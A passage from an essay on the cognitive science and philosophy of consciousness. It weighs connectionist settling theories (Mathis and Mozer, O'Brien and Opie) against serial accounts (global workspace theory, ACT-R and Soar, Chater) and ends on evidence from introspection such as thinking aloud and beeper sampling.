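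Together the simulations show that settled states can keep a calculation accurate, force a decision and influence other modules, all functions that people often attribute to conscious states. Mathis and Mozer assumed for the sake of argument that settled states are conscious, and the simulations do not show that they are. They also wired the addition module's well-formed states by hand, so the module did not have to learn them.

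### Three experiments in a model

Two years later, Mathis and Mozer's *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* compared models of the same type with results from human subjects. In the first experiment, by the psychologist Tony Marcel, subjects saw three words in a row and had to decide whether the last was a real word. The middle word was ambiguous. For instance, subjects might see "tree", then "bark", then either "twig" or "growl". The middle word was either clearly visible for half a second or shown for about 10 milliseconds and then masked, so that subjects were not aware of it.

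The table gives the time saved on the last word, compared with trials where the first and last words were unrelated to the middle one. The model's times are in update cycles.

| Last word | People, middle word seen | People, middle word masked | Model, seen | Model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the meaning the first word suggests | 42 ms | 37 ms | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Fits the other meaning | −6 ms | 28 ms | 0.1 | 1.1 |

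When people saw the ambiguous word, only the meaning that fitted the context helped them, but both meanings helped when they did not see it. In the model, a clearly presented word made the network settle on one meaning, which strengthened that meaning far more than the other. A masked word partly activated both meanings before the network returned to rest, so both became a little easier to reach. Mathis and Mozer concluded that a network must select one meaning before the word can become conscious. They predicted that a stronger context would reduce the help from the meaning that did not fit the context, even when the word was masked.

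In the second experiment, people responded to a flash of light without seeing it. A square appears for 50 milliseconds, then another square appears on each side of it. If the side squares begin about 10 milliseconds after the first, people see a solid bar. If the delay is about 75 milliseconds, they report only the side squares, and if it is about 120, they see the central square followed by the others. But when Fehrer and Raab asked people in 1962 to respond as soon as anything appeared, the responses took about 160 milliseconds at every delay.

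Mathis and Mozer modelled this with one module for perceiving the squares and another for responding. The perceptual module settled on the bar at a short delay, on the side squares alone at a medium delay, and on the central square and then the side squares at a long delay. The response module took 54 cycles at the short delay and 51 at the other two. It reacted to the first wave of activity from the central square, whether or not the perceptual module settled on that square. The model does not explain why the side squares hide the central one, because Mathis and Mozer built that suppression in.

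In the third experiment, Levy and Pashler showed people a degraded word and asked for a hurried answer followed by an unhurried one. The unhurried answer was correct 99 per cent of the time after a correct first answer and 93 per cent after a wrong one. To imitate this, Mathis and Mozer forced the network into the nearest stable state after 20 cycles and then let it continue. Its final answer was correct 100 per cent of the time after a correct first answer and 90 per cent after a wrong one. In the model, settling early on the wrong word makes it harder to reach the right one. But Mathis and Mozer acknowledge that some third factor may affect both answers. Harder words, for example, would produce more errors in both.

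In the two-module simulation, a short-lived state could not move a second module into a new stable state, but in the 1996 models, short-lived activity is enough to prime a meaning or trigger a response to a flash. Unsettled activity can evidently have crude effects, while finer discriminations may require a settled state. Mathis and Mozer therefore predicted that the gap between responding and awareness would shrink if people had to tell a square from a circle instead of detecting a flash.

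### Experience as stability itself

The boldest version of this argument is in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999), which holds that a stable pattern of activity in a network of nerve cells is an experience, whatever effects it goes on to have. O'Brien and Opie call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by the nature of the brain's representations, whereas a process theory, such as global workspace theory, explains it by what the brain does with them.

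O'Brien and Opie focus on stability because of how networks store and use information. A network's connection weights hold everything it has learned, mixed together, and a pattern of activity makes one item explicit. While the network is settling, its activity changes too quickly to have a definite meaning, and other networks cannot make full use of it. On their view, the weights do the unconscious processing, and conscious experience is the product. They add that nerve cells fire at random even in dreamless sleep, so activity alone cannot be enough for experience.

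In this theory, experience arises in many parts of the brain at once. O'Brien and Opie compare it to a multitrack recording, in which each instrument has its own track. They cite a patient with brain damage who could no longer see motion. Tea seemed frozen as she poured it, although the rest of her vision appeared normal. They argue that if damage to one area removes one element of experience and leaves the others, the simplest explanation is that each area produces its own element.

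The table compares the four accounts on the two readings of the argument's conclusion.

| Account | What has to settle | Must a content be a stable state? | Is a stable state enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart and colleagues | A large subset of the brain's units | No, slow settling gives an unclear impression | Yes, within that subset |
| Smolensky | Large regions of the network | Yes | No |
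| Mathis and Mozer | Any module | Yes | Only if it is well formed and does not set off an overlearned process |
| O'Brien and Opie | Any network of nerve cells | Yes | Yes |

O'Brien and Opie also differ from the others about time. They put the time needed for stability at tens of milliseconds, which would allow around ten experiences in the half-second that Rumelhart and colleagues assign to one. They define stability as simultaneous firing at a constant rate, but a cell that fires 20 times a second produces only one spike every 50 milliseconds on average, and one spike can't show whether the rate is constant. Over such a short time, stability would have to be a property of large groups of similar cells.

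### Competition and resonance

Later accounts give a larger role to interaction between brain areas. In *Consciousness: converging insights from connectionist modeling and neuroscience*, Maia and Cleeremans (2005) describe a competition between representations spread across the brain. Signals from the front of the brain favour some representations over others, and the winning coalition supplies the conscious content. Maia and Cleeremans regard attention, working memory and the control of behaviour as aspects of the same competition. They describe this competition as global constraint satisfaction and note that such models closely resemble global workspace models.

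The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg holds that all conscious states are resonant states. In his theory, incoming signals activate an expectation, which sends signals back. If the expectation matches the input, the two strengthen and prolong each other, which he calls resonance. If they do not match, the brain drops the expectation and tries another. He does not claim that every resonant state is conscious. He also uses resonance to explain learning, which he says happens when a match lasts long enough for the brain to change its connections.

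In *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, Ji, Elmoznino, Deane and colleagues (2024) use attractors to explain why experiences are hard to put into words. Many different patterns of activity lead to the same attractor, so settling discards detail, and putting the experience into words discards more. For example, the network in Mathis and Mozer's model of ambiguous words had 50 units and 20 attractors for word meanings. A pattern over 50 on/off units can carry up to 50 bits, but specifying which of the 20 attractors the network has reached takes only about 4.3 bits.

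Ji and colleagues use attractors in working memory to explain why people's recollections are less detailed than their original experiences. If they are right, the original experience must have included some of the detail that settling removes, which is a problem for anyone who identifies experience with the settled state.

### Stable activity without experience

If stability is enough for experience, all stable activity should be conscious. Several commentaries on O'Brien and Opie's article, published in the same journal, offer counterexamples. Cleeremans and Jiménez mention the eye's light receptors, which can hold a stable pattern that nobody experiences directly. Gilman points out that a resting network firing at its usual background rate also looks stable.

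Zorzi and Umiltà cite patients with neglect, who ignore everything on their left after damage to the right side of the brain. One patient could not detect letters on the left, yet responded faster to a word on the right after a related word had appeared on the left. Zorzi and Umiltà infer that the patient's brain had formed a stable but unconscious representation of the unseen word.

The neglect result is weaker than it looks, because an effect on behaviour shows that the brain processed a stimulus but not that any network settled. Mathis and Mozer's model of ambiguous words produced the same kind of benefit from a word whose representation never became stable. Zorzi and Umiltà themselves mention that representations from the neglected side may fail to stabilise.

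O'Brien and Opie make a different objection to experiments of this type, arguing that subjects may have been briefly conscious of the stimulus and then forgotten it. In one experiment, researchers played ambiguous sentences in one ear and hints about their meaning in the other, and asked people to paraphrase the sentences. The hints influenced the paraphrases, although people could afterwards report almost nothing about the hints. When later experimenters controlled attention more carefully, the effect disappeared.

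In a commentary, Velmans answers with an experiment in which conscious and unconscious hints had different effects. Subjects completed the sentence "She looked ____ in her new coat" with either "smug" or "cosy" while the word "snug" played in the other ear. If "snug" was just loud enough to detect, they tended to choose "smug", which sounds like it. If it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which is close to it in meaning. Momentary awareness cannot easily explain this reversal. The result is good evidence that people can process meaning unconsciously, but again it does not show that the unconscious meaning was stable.

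The light receptors and resting networks are therefore a bigger problem for O'Brien and Opie than the behavioural experiments are. Smolensky's version avoids this problem because he requires a pattern to extend over large regions and does not claim that even this is sufficient for consciousness. But something other than stability must then explain why some stable patterns are conscious and others are not.

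### One experience or many

A brain with hundreds of networks could have hundreds of stable patterns at once. Coltheart illustrates the problem with a trainspotter who has just identified a distant train when a plane appears above it. One network has settled on the train and another on the plane. According to O'Brien and Opie, the trainspotter is conscious of both, but Coltheart reports being conscious of only one thing at a time.

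O'Brien and Opie reply that experience normally has many parts. A reader sees the page, feels the chair and hears noises outside at the same time. Attention selects one of these for extra processing, which generates further stable patterns and so a richer experience. Coltheart objects that this only changes the labels. O'Brien and Opie use "conscious but unattended" for representations that other psychologists call unconscious, and they still need a process to explain how these differ from attended ones.

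The multitrack view also has to explain why the parts of an experience agree. O'Brien and Opie suggest that the sight, sound and feel of a keystroke seem simultaneous because the corresponding patterns occur together, and seem to be in one place because each pattern includes information about location. But two networks that settle separately could represent the same keystroke in two different places. They will agree reliably only if they influence each other or receive inputs that already agree. If the influence is strong enough, they behave as one larger network and settle together.

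In Maia and Cleeremans's brain-wide competition, the winning coalition is coherent because its members support one another, and competition prevents many coalitions from winning at once. The theory can thus explain why people usually have one coherent conscious content at a time. This explanation requires giving up the idea that each network produces its own experience, which makes the theory more like global workspace theory.

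### The experience of change

People see birds fly and hear melodies rise, and neither experience seems static. Lloyd, Mangan and Reeke, three of the commentators on O'Brien and Opie, doubt that stable patterns can account for this. O'Brien and Opie answer that a stream of experience may be a series of stable states that pass too quickly for anyone to notice the transitions. A film similarly creates the appearance of smooth movement from still frames.

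The comparison with film leaves a gap, because having experiences in succession is not enough to experience the succession itself. Someone could see a bird on the left and then, in a separate experience, see it on the right, without experiencing it as moving. For motion, a better reply is that a stable pattern in a motion area of the brain could represent continuing movement, just as a speedometer needle can stay still at 50 while the car moves. The case of the patient who saw frozen tea suggests that the brain does represent motion separately from position.

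A melody is harder to explain with stable states, since its notes change and the listener hears each in relation to the ones before. A stable state could represent the last few notes together, but it would have to last long enough to do this and still end in time for the next note. Dennett and Westbury propose a looser idea of stability, under which a network that repeats a cycle is stable even though its activity keeps changing. That would accommodate more experiences of change, but it would abandon O'Brien and Opie's requirement of a constant firing rate.

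A related objection, from Vinter and Perruchet, is that people who hear an unfamiliar language are conscious of it before their networks have learned to divide it into words. If only trained networks can reach stable states, these listeners should hear nothing. But a network can settle without having learned the right answer, and areas that handle simple sounds may settle even if those for words cannot. In O'Brien and Opie's own example, an English speaker who hears the news in French is conscious of the sounds but does not have the experience of understanding them.

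### Cause or effect

Conscious contents may be stable only because the access that makes them conscious also stabilizes them. When a content enters a global workspace, the areas that receive it may send signals back to the area it came from, and these signals could keep the original pattern going. In a commentary, Church suggests a similar possibility, that stability matters because a lasting event can play a lasting part in what the brain does.

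In Mathis and Mozer's two-module simulation, the first module had to stay in its state before the second would change, which seems to favour the opposite order. But they held the first module in its state themselves, and the second had no connections back to it. In a brain with connections in both directions, each area could help stabilise the other, and there might be no single starting point.

O'Brien and Opie reject the idea that access comes first because they think it makes experience powerless. They argue that if pain consisted in its effects on thought and behaviour, it could not cause them, and that experience could have effects only if it were an intrinsic property of a brain state, such as stability. This argument works against a theory that identifies an experience with all its effects. It is weaker against one that identifies the experience with the first few hundred milliseconds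 of its spread through the brain, because that spread could still cause what the person says a second later.

Dennett and Westbury ask what would follow if some stable patterns had no influence on behaviour. O'Brien and Opie are committed to calling such patterns conscious, while a process theorist would say they are not. Ordinary experiments cannot decide between these answers, because such a pattern could not influence a report. Experiments can, however, measure whether the pattern for a content stabilises before information about that content spreads through the brain. If the pattern regularly stabilised only afterwards, stability could not be what first gives the content access to the rest of the brain.

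## The argument that conscious thought is a serial process

Defenders of the serial view start from activities such as multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head, and infer that conscious thought in general runs like a computer program. Few deny that most of the brain's work is parallel, but they claim that this work becomes conscious thought only by passing through a process that does one thing at a time.

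### A person with squared paper

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) analysed what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person can see only a limited number of symbols at a glance and must look again to see more. Nobody can tell at a glance, for instance, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person is also in one of a limited number of "states of mind". The state of mind and the symbols in view together determine what the person does next, which may be to change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter a different state of mind.

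Turing then described a machine that does the same while reading one symbol at a time, and wrote that this symbol is the only one of which the machine is "directly aware" (the quotation marks are Turing's). The paper is about what can be calculated and contains no theory of the brain.

Turing also showed how little the person needs to keep in mind. Someone could do one step at each sitting, leave a note on how to continue, forget everything until the next sitting, and still get the right answer. The written record and the order of the steps keep the calculation consistent, so no moment of awareness has to contain all of it. But Turing assumed that the person can recognise symbols, and recognising a handwritten 7 is the kind of task that settling networks are supposed to explain.

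### One rule at a time

Psychologists turned Turing's picture into working models of thought with production systems, which consist of if-then rules (productions) acting on a small working memory. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) traces one of the best known, Soar, to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work between the 1950s and the 1970s. Soar and its main rival, ACT-R, are cognitive architectures, programs meant to model the fixed mechanisms behind all thinking. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes the cycle they share. The system selects a single internal action based on the contents of working memory, the action changes those contents, and the system selects again. In models of human behaviour, each action takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a separate module for planning or language, because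 complex thought is supposed to come from long sequences of these cycles.

Suppose a person adds 3 + 4 + 2 as ACT-R describes. Working memory consists of a few buffers. The goal buffer contains the three numbers, with 3 as the total so far, and the retrieval buffer has just received the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 from long-term memory. The system compares the conditions of its rules with the buffers, and two rules match. The first applies when the sum of the total and the next number has been retrieved. It makes that sum the new total and starts retrieving the sum of the new total and the last number. The second rule counts on from 3 with the fingers. ACT-R chooses the rule with the higher utility, a learned estimate of how worthwhile the rule is. When the first rule fires, the total becomes 7 and retrieval of 7 + 2 begins. The rule that gives the answer cannot fire until the 9 is retrieved.

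According to *Metacognitive threshold* (2023), a step that waits for memory takes the retrieval time plus 50 milliseconds. The sum needs two retrievals and three rules (one to make the first request, one to update the total and one to answer), so if each retrieval took 300 milliseconds, it would take 750 milliseconds. The sum is strictly serial because the second request contains the 7 that the first one produced.

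Much still happens in parallel even here. In *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) describe a version of ACT-R in which each module is essentially serial but the modules for seeing, moving and thinking run at once. The limit of one rule at a time therefore needs a justification, and *Score* (2023) gives two. One is experimental evidence for a central bottleneck, such as the delays when people do two tasks at once. The other is that rules firing together could make contradictory changes. In the sum above, the retrieval rule would set the total to 7 while the finger-counting rule set it to 4.

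The second reason makes serial order a source of coherence, but not the only possible one. In a settling network, units for contradictory totals would inhibit each other until only one stayed active, without a rule about taking turns. Soar is less strictly serial than ACT-R. Its rules fire in parallel to propose and compare possible actions, called operators, and only the final choice is exclusive. If the rules don't single out one operator, Soar treats that failure as a new problem to solve. Another architecture, Sigma, comes close to combining the two views. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), Sigma's constraints exchange messages first, and each decision uses the resulting state.

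The EPIC architecture seems to fire several production rules at the same time. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) argues that these amount to one larger rule, so the bottleneck remains. But if any group of rules that fire together counts as one rule, no experiment could show two rules firing at once. The claim that there is a bottleneck is testable only if something limits how much a single rule can do.

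### One content for the whole brain

Production systems leave open which of their operations are conscious, a gap that global workspace theory fills. Baars, who first proposed the theory, compared the mind to a theatre in which a few actors perform on a lit stage before a large audience of unconscious specialists in the dark. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version for the brain, and *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) explains how it works.

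Many specialised brain circuits process information unconsciously and in parallel. Nerve cells with long connections, scattered through the brain but especially dense at the front, can link these circuits. When some of these "workspace" cells become active, they send signals back to a circuit that amplify its activity, and the circuit in turn helps to keep them active. This loop sustains itself and suppresses competing activity. It makes the circuit's information available to systems for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention, and Dehaene and Naccache identify this availability with being conscious of the information. The selection happens without a supervisor. Random activity among the workspace cells keeps starting new candidate patterns of activity, and the person's goals and surroundings favour some over others.

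Dehaene and Naccache use the theory to explain why people can report some mental processes and not others. A person multiplying 32 by 47 is conscious of the main steps, such as multiplying 2 by 7, but not of how the answer 14 came to mind. On their account, the brain can broadcast the plan and the intermediate results because they are patterns of activity, but it cannot broadcast the connection strengths that the answer 14 depends on. Whether a task takes conscious effort has little to do with how much computation it requires. Recognising a face requires far more than subtracting 8 from 21, yet only the subtraction takes conscious effort, because the brain has no ready-made circuit for it.

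They cite an experiment by Merikle and colleagues in which people had to say whether a string of symbols was red or green, just after seeing the word RED or GREEN or having it masked. Normally a mismatched word slows the answer. When 75 per cent of the words were mismatched, people learned to expect the opposite colour and answered faster on the mismatches, but only if they could see the word. Mismatched words that were masked still slowed them. In a lecture, *Putting neurons in culture*, Dehaene describes a more direct test of chaining. Even when people had not seen a masked digit, they could name it, add 2 to it, or say whether it was smaller or larger than 5 better than chance, but they could not add 2 and then compare the result with 5.

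These results suggest that consciousness is needed for joining unfamiliar operations. They are weaker evidence that steps *produce* conscious contents. A workspace state is a self-sustaining pattern that emerges from mutual influence, so it closely resembles a settled state. Dehaene and Naccache expect it to need about 100 milliseconds of stability. The competition also guarantees only that contents become conscious one at a time. In a strictly serial process, each broadcast has to supply something that the next content uses.

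### The human Turing machine

In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) combined the workspace with ACT-R in a theory of how one broadcast leads to the next. They illustrated it with a task in which a viewer sees three patches of moving dots. The dots in the central patch move up or down, and the viewer uses their direction to choose the upper or lower patch. The viewer then has to look left or right, in the direction the dots in the chosen patch are moving.

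In the first step, cells that respond to motion send evidence to groups of cells. Each group represents a production, such as "use the upper patch" or "use the lower patch". A group's activity rises as evidence arrives, and the groups inhibit one another. When one group reaches a threshold, it sets off a burst of activity across the brain, which corresponds to a rule firing in ACT-R. If "use the lower patch" wins, the burst changes the state of memory cells, which then strengthen the lower patch's influence on the next competition. That competition is between "look left" and "look right", and it uses different evidence. Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds.

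The threshold also stops small errors from growing over a long calculation, because it turns a graded advantage into a definite choice. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out this danger in the 1950s. Cleanup also stopped errors from growing in Mathis and Mozer's addition module, so this benefit does not favour either view.

Zylberberg and colleagues call strict seriality only a first approximation. In their scheme, evidence about left and right can build up a little before the viewer knows which patch matters. They also cite an experiment in which people had to add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5. The participants seemed to start comparing before they had finished adding.

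Their group has built two kinds of network model. In a 2010 simulation, a network of realistic nerve cells performed two independent tasks. It processed sensory input in parallel but produced responses one at a time, and it reproduced the errors and response times from a range of experiments on interference. Because the tasks were independent, the model shows one task waiting for another, but not one step using the result of the previous step.

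The second model does have a chain of steps. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that counts from one number to another, such as from 2 to 6. It stores the current count and the final number by briefly strengthening connections between a "pointer", which stands for the variable, and the cells for a particular number. Five productions then fire in turn. The first finds the successor of the current count, the second makes it the new count, the third clears the successor cells, the fourth refreshes the memory of the final number before it fades, and the fifth checks whether the count has reached the final number. If it has, a sixth stops the process. Counting from 2 to 6 therefore takes 21 productions, four rounds of five and one to stop. At the 2011 estimate of 100 to 250 milliseconds each, that would take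 about two to five seconds, which is slow for an adult. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that practice can build frequently used sequences into the connections.

The first two productions were originally one, which both found the next number and updated the count. In that version, the cells for 2 activated the cells for 3, these activated the cells for 4, and the count ran out of control. Splitting the production in two fixed this. The steps therefore have to run in order for this network's state to stay coherent, because letting everything interact at once destroys that coherence.

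The pointers also help with two objects of the same type, which were difficult for the room network. Both variables use the same number cells, so the network can retrieve only one value at a time, but the strengthened connections preserve the other. A related network used pointers for colours and positions to rearrange three columns of coloured blocks into a single column in a given order.

Both networks show that nerve-like units could run a program. They do not show that the brain runs one this way, because Zylberberg and colleagues set every parameter of the counting network by hand and left learning aside. Zylberberg and colleagues also say that within a step the computation "proceeds in parallel and settles in a choice". But to choose a production, the network only has to pick one option from a list, whereas a person looking at a room has to fit many parts together.

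### A habit or a design

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that the serial stream of thought is a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as a program running on another computer, such as an old games console imitated by a laptop. In his account, the hardware is the parallel brain, and the program is a set of habits that people acquire largely from their culture. One important habit is talking to oneself, since hearing one's own question can prompt parts of the brain that would not otherwise have responded. Dennett rejected the idea of a single place or moment at which a content becomes conscious. He argued that several versions of an event develop in parallel, and that the brain achieves only a rough and partial serial order.

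Workspace theorists attribute seriality to anatomy instead. An animal with the right long-distance connections should have one dominant content at a time, even without a culture. On Dennett's account, an animal or infant without the cultural habits would have a much less orderly stream of consciousness.

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, make seriality part of the definition of their Conscious Turing Machine. At every tick, each of a very large number of unconscious processors submits a "chunk", which is a short message with a weight for its importance. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner enters a short-term memory that holds exactly one chunk, whereas Baars allowed several actors on his stage. That chunk is the machine's entire conscious content at that tick, and the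 machine then broadcasts it to every processor.

This machine is strictly serial in that its stage holds one chunk at a time, but it is hardly serial in how one content leads to the next. With ten million processors, roughly the number of columns of cells in the human cortex, the Blums' rules require a tree of between 24 and 69 levels. If a chunk climbs one level per tick, a processor's reply to a broadcast takes at least 24 ticks to reach the stage. Chunks that were already climbing occupy the stage in the meantime, so no content can depend on the one immediately before it. The tournament also does not make contents coherent, because it only selects among messages that single processors have composed. A message that combines a sunset with the sound of waves must have been put together before it entered the tournament.

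### Chater's cycle of thought

The psychologist Nick Chater argues that conscious thought is serial, although he starts from the same premise as the defenders of settling, that nerve cells are slow and interconnected. He told Nautilus in *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* (2018) that the brain is "a sequential processor, thinking one thought at a time". In his account, the brain forms each thought by combining fragments of perception, language and memory until they make sense, as when someone suddenly sees a cow's face in a confusing picture. People are conscious only of the result of this process.

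In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Chater argues that a network of slow cells can solve a hard problem only if a vast number of them cooperate. Since the cells are densely interconnected, he finds it hard to see how they could cooperate on two problems at once. He concludes that the network must take one giant step at a time, several times a second, and that no other thinking can go on in the background.

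Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, accept much of Chater's book but are not convinced that people have only one thought at a time. Blackmore tried to catch herself having two at once. While she was brushing her teeth, a train of thought about internet memes seemed to continue as she noticed that her two minutes were nearly up. She grants that the two thoughts may have alternated too fast for her to tell. Their stronger objection concerns walking while listening to a conversation. Chater says that walking is automatic and involves no real interpretation, but his reason seems to be that the walker is not attending to it. If something doesn't count as a thought because it runs alongside another thought, then people have one thought at a time by definition.

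Another, simpler objection is that interconnection does not limit a network to one task. Every telephone in a country is connected to every other, yet the network carries many calls at once. Two groups of cells would interfere only if they shared units or influenced each other strongly, so Chater needs evidence about how strong the connections are and which ones are in use. His conclusion may be right for two problems that need the same cells, such as two multiplications, but it would not follow for multiplying while walking.

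Chater's cycle is another version of the hybrid that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed in 1986, since the parts of each thought come together in parallel. According to Chater, people often give contradictory answers when asked the same question in slightly different words, because they improvise each answer afresh, based on precedent. If so, a person's thoughts can each be coherent without forming a coherent set of beliefs.

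### Thoughts with parts

Some defenders of programs think settling networks cannot produce the right kind of content, whatever order it arrives in. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. If thoughts are structures made of symbols, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different places. They argued that a network could just as well have a stable state for one thought and none for the other. If its designers add structured symbols to prevent this, the network becomes a way to build a symbol-processing machine, and systematicity is explained by the symbols.

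Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without having a separate symbol in each place. His method, the tensor product, multiplies a pattern for each item by a pattern for its role and adds up the results. It can distinguish a room with a red bed and a blue sofa from one with a blue bed and a red sofa, which the room network could not do. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the role of bed be (1, 1) and that of sofa (1, −1). Four units are enough, one for each pairing of a colour number with a role number:

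red bed + blue sofa = (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

blue bed + red sofa = (0, 0, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 0, 0) = (1, −1, 1, 1)

We can find the colour of the bed by multiplying the first two numbers by (1, 1) and adding the results, then doing the same with the last two. The first room gives (2, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 2), which is blue. Every unit helps represent both pieces of furniture, and the objects did not have to be processed one at a time.

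Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern exist only in the mathematical description, so unlike real symbols, they cannot cause anything. They added that Smolensky had shown that a network *can* be systematic but had not explained why human minds always are. The first objection seems overstated, because the network can recover each part and act on it. The second is more convincing, although training may supply some of the answer. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard neural network on a long series of small invented languages. It then interpreted new combinations of made-up words about as well as people did, but still had trouble with outputs longer than those in its training.

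Whichever side is right, the argument is about the structure of thought and has little bearing on whether thinking is serial. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that a symbol-processing machine can carry out many operations in parallel, and the tensor product stores all the parts of a structured content at once. Even if thoughts have parts, it does not follow that the mind assembles those parts one after another.

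### Inside a step or between steps

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that processing within each step is parallel. They disagree about whether conscious contents are coherent because their parts constrain one another within a step or because the steps come in the right order.

The simplest account would be that settling makes the content of each moment coherent, while order and memory keep a train of thought coherent. The models give examples of both. A network can settle on one reading of a Necker cube and exclude the other without a sequence of operations. In the counting network, the count will go wrong if the successor cells are not cleared in time, even if each production wins its competition cleanly. Chater's contradictory answers also fit this account, as does Turing's forgetful calculator, who works from notes.

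It is hard to say where one step ends. Zylberberg and colleagues describe recordings from monkeys that had to trace a curve to a coloured marker and then find a disc of the same colour. Cells in the primary visual cortex responded to the picture after about 41 milliseconds. Their response to the correct curve and marker had grown stronger by 192 milliseconds, and their response to the matching disc grew stronger at about 435 milliseconds. The search needed the colour that the tracing had found, so the second step depended on the first. But tracing itself seems to work by activity spreading between neighbouring cells, much as in a settling network.

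This all took less than half a second, the time within which Rumelhart and colleagues expected processing to be essentially parallel. If a conscious content lasts that long, a short program can produce a single content. If contents last only tens of milliseconds, as O'Brien and Opie believe, the monkeys may have had several in a row, each formed by its own settling. Without an independent way to tell when one content ends and the next begins, the recordings are compatible with both descriptions.

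## What people report about their own thinking

When people recognise a friend's face, it seems to arrive whole, and they don't notice themselves assembling it from eyes, nose and mouth. The meaning of "bark" in a sentence about a tree seems to arrive the same way, as does the answer to a riddle sometimes. Deliberate thought seems to come in steps. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 can say that they got 340 first and then 68. Introspection therefore seems to support both views, since contents that arrive whole look like the result of parallel settling, and thoughts that come one after another look like serial reasoning.

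Both arguments assume that people describe their experience correctly and that the experience reveals how the brain produced it. The second assumption is much harder to defend.

### A stream with resting places

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James described consciousness as a stream, with "nothing jointed" about it. He compared its pace to the life of a bird, which alternates between flying and perching. The perches are images or words that the mind can hold for a while. The flights between them are feelings of relation, such as a feeling of "but" or "if".

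James's perches resemble the stable states of the hybrid view. He thought the brain's equilibrium was always shifting, and compared it to a kaleidoscope in which some patterns linger and others pass quickly. But he thought the flights were conscious too, because he saw no reason for consciousness to cease if the brain never stops rearranging itself. O'Brien and Opie hold that only stable patterns are experiences, so they would have to deny that the flights are conscious.

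James also denied that a thought about several things has a separate part for each of them. In his example, a speaker who says "the pack of cards is on the table" has the whole thought as an intention before saying the first word, and it stays present, with changing emphasis, throughout the sentence. On this account, a sequence of words can express a thought that was not itself sequential. The brain might still have assembled the intention in steps before the speaker became aware of it, which James could not have detected by introspection.

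William James acknowledged the limits of introspection. He compared trying to observe a "flight" of thought, the transition from one idea to the next, to seizing a spinning top to catch its motion. The observer stops the flight and notices only a word or an image. If James was right, introspection makes thought look more like a row of separate items than it is.

In the early 1900s, psychologists at the University of Würzburg in Germany tried to observe thinking under controlled conditions. Karl Marbe asked people to lift two weights and say which was heavier. They answered easily and could describe sensations and images, but found nothing they could identify as the judging itself. Henry Watt showed people a word and asked for a related one, such as a more general term. He had them describe one stage of the task at a time, and they often had nothing to describe from the stage in which they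 searched for the answer. Other Würzburg subjects reported thoughts that contained no words or images.

Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, replied that his trained observers did find faint images in such thoughts. Each side could accuse the other's observers of missing or inventing images, and no independent measurement could show who was right. Ericsson and Simon (1980) note in *Verbal Reports as Data* that Robert Woodworth later concluded that the cases without images were mostly recall, not thought. That would explain why observers noticed nothing, since people are rarely aware of how they recall a familiar fact.

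### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon wanted to make people's reports about their own thinking respectable again by limiting what experimenters ask for. In their preferred method, people say whatever is going through their minds while they work on a task, and the experimenter doesn't ask them to explain anything.

Ericsson and Simon's model assumes that people can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds about four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might mention 7 times 45, the intermediate product 315 and the answer 765. People can report only the result of retrieving a fact such as 7 times 5 from long-term memory, or of recognising a familiar object, which takes perhaps 50 to 100 milliseconds. Ericsson and Simon expect people to be able to report operations as short as a second or two, but no shorter.

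Within those limits, the reports can be very accurate. In one experiment, people stated a rule and then sorted cards, and they put the card where they had said it would go on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Thinking aloud may slow people down a little, but it usually doesn't change their performance. Asking for explanations is riskier. When clinical psychologists had to explain their judgements as they made them, they took two or three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently.

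These records are the best introspective evidence for the serial view because they can show that one result depended on another, which a report that only listed thoughts in order would not. Suppose the person multiplying 17 by 45 says 325 instead of 315 and then gives the answer as 775. Both numbers are too high by ten, so the person almost certainly used the 325 to reach the answer.

But thinking aloud would make almost any process look serial at some level. A speaker can say only one thing at a time, so two simultaneous thoughts would come out in sequence. Whatever happens within each second or so is also missing from the record, whether a network is settling or a series of rapid steps is taking place.

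### Thoughts caught by a beeper

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt samples people's experience in ordinary life rather than during laboratory tasks. Volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them soon afterwards.

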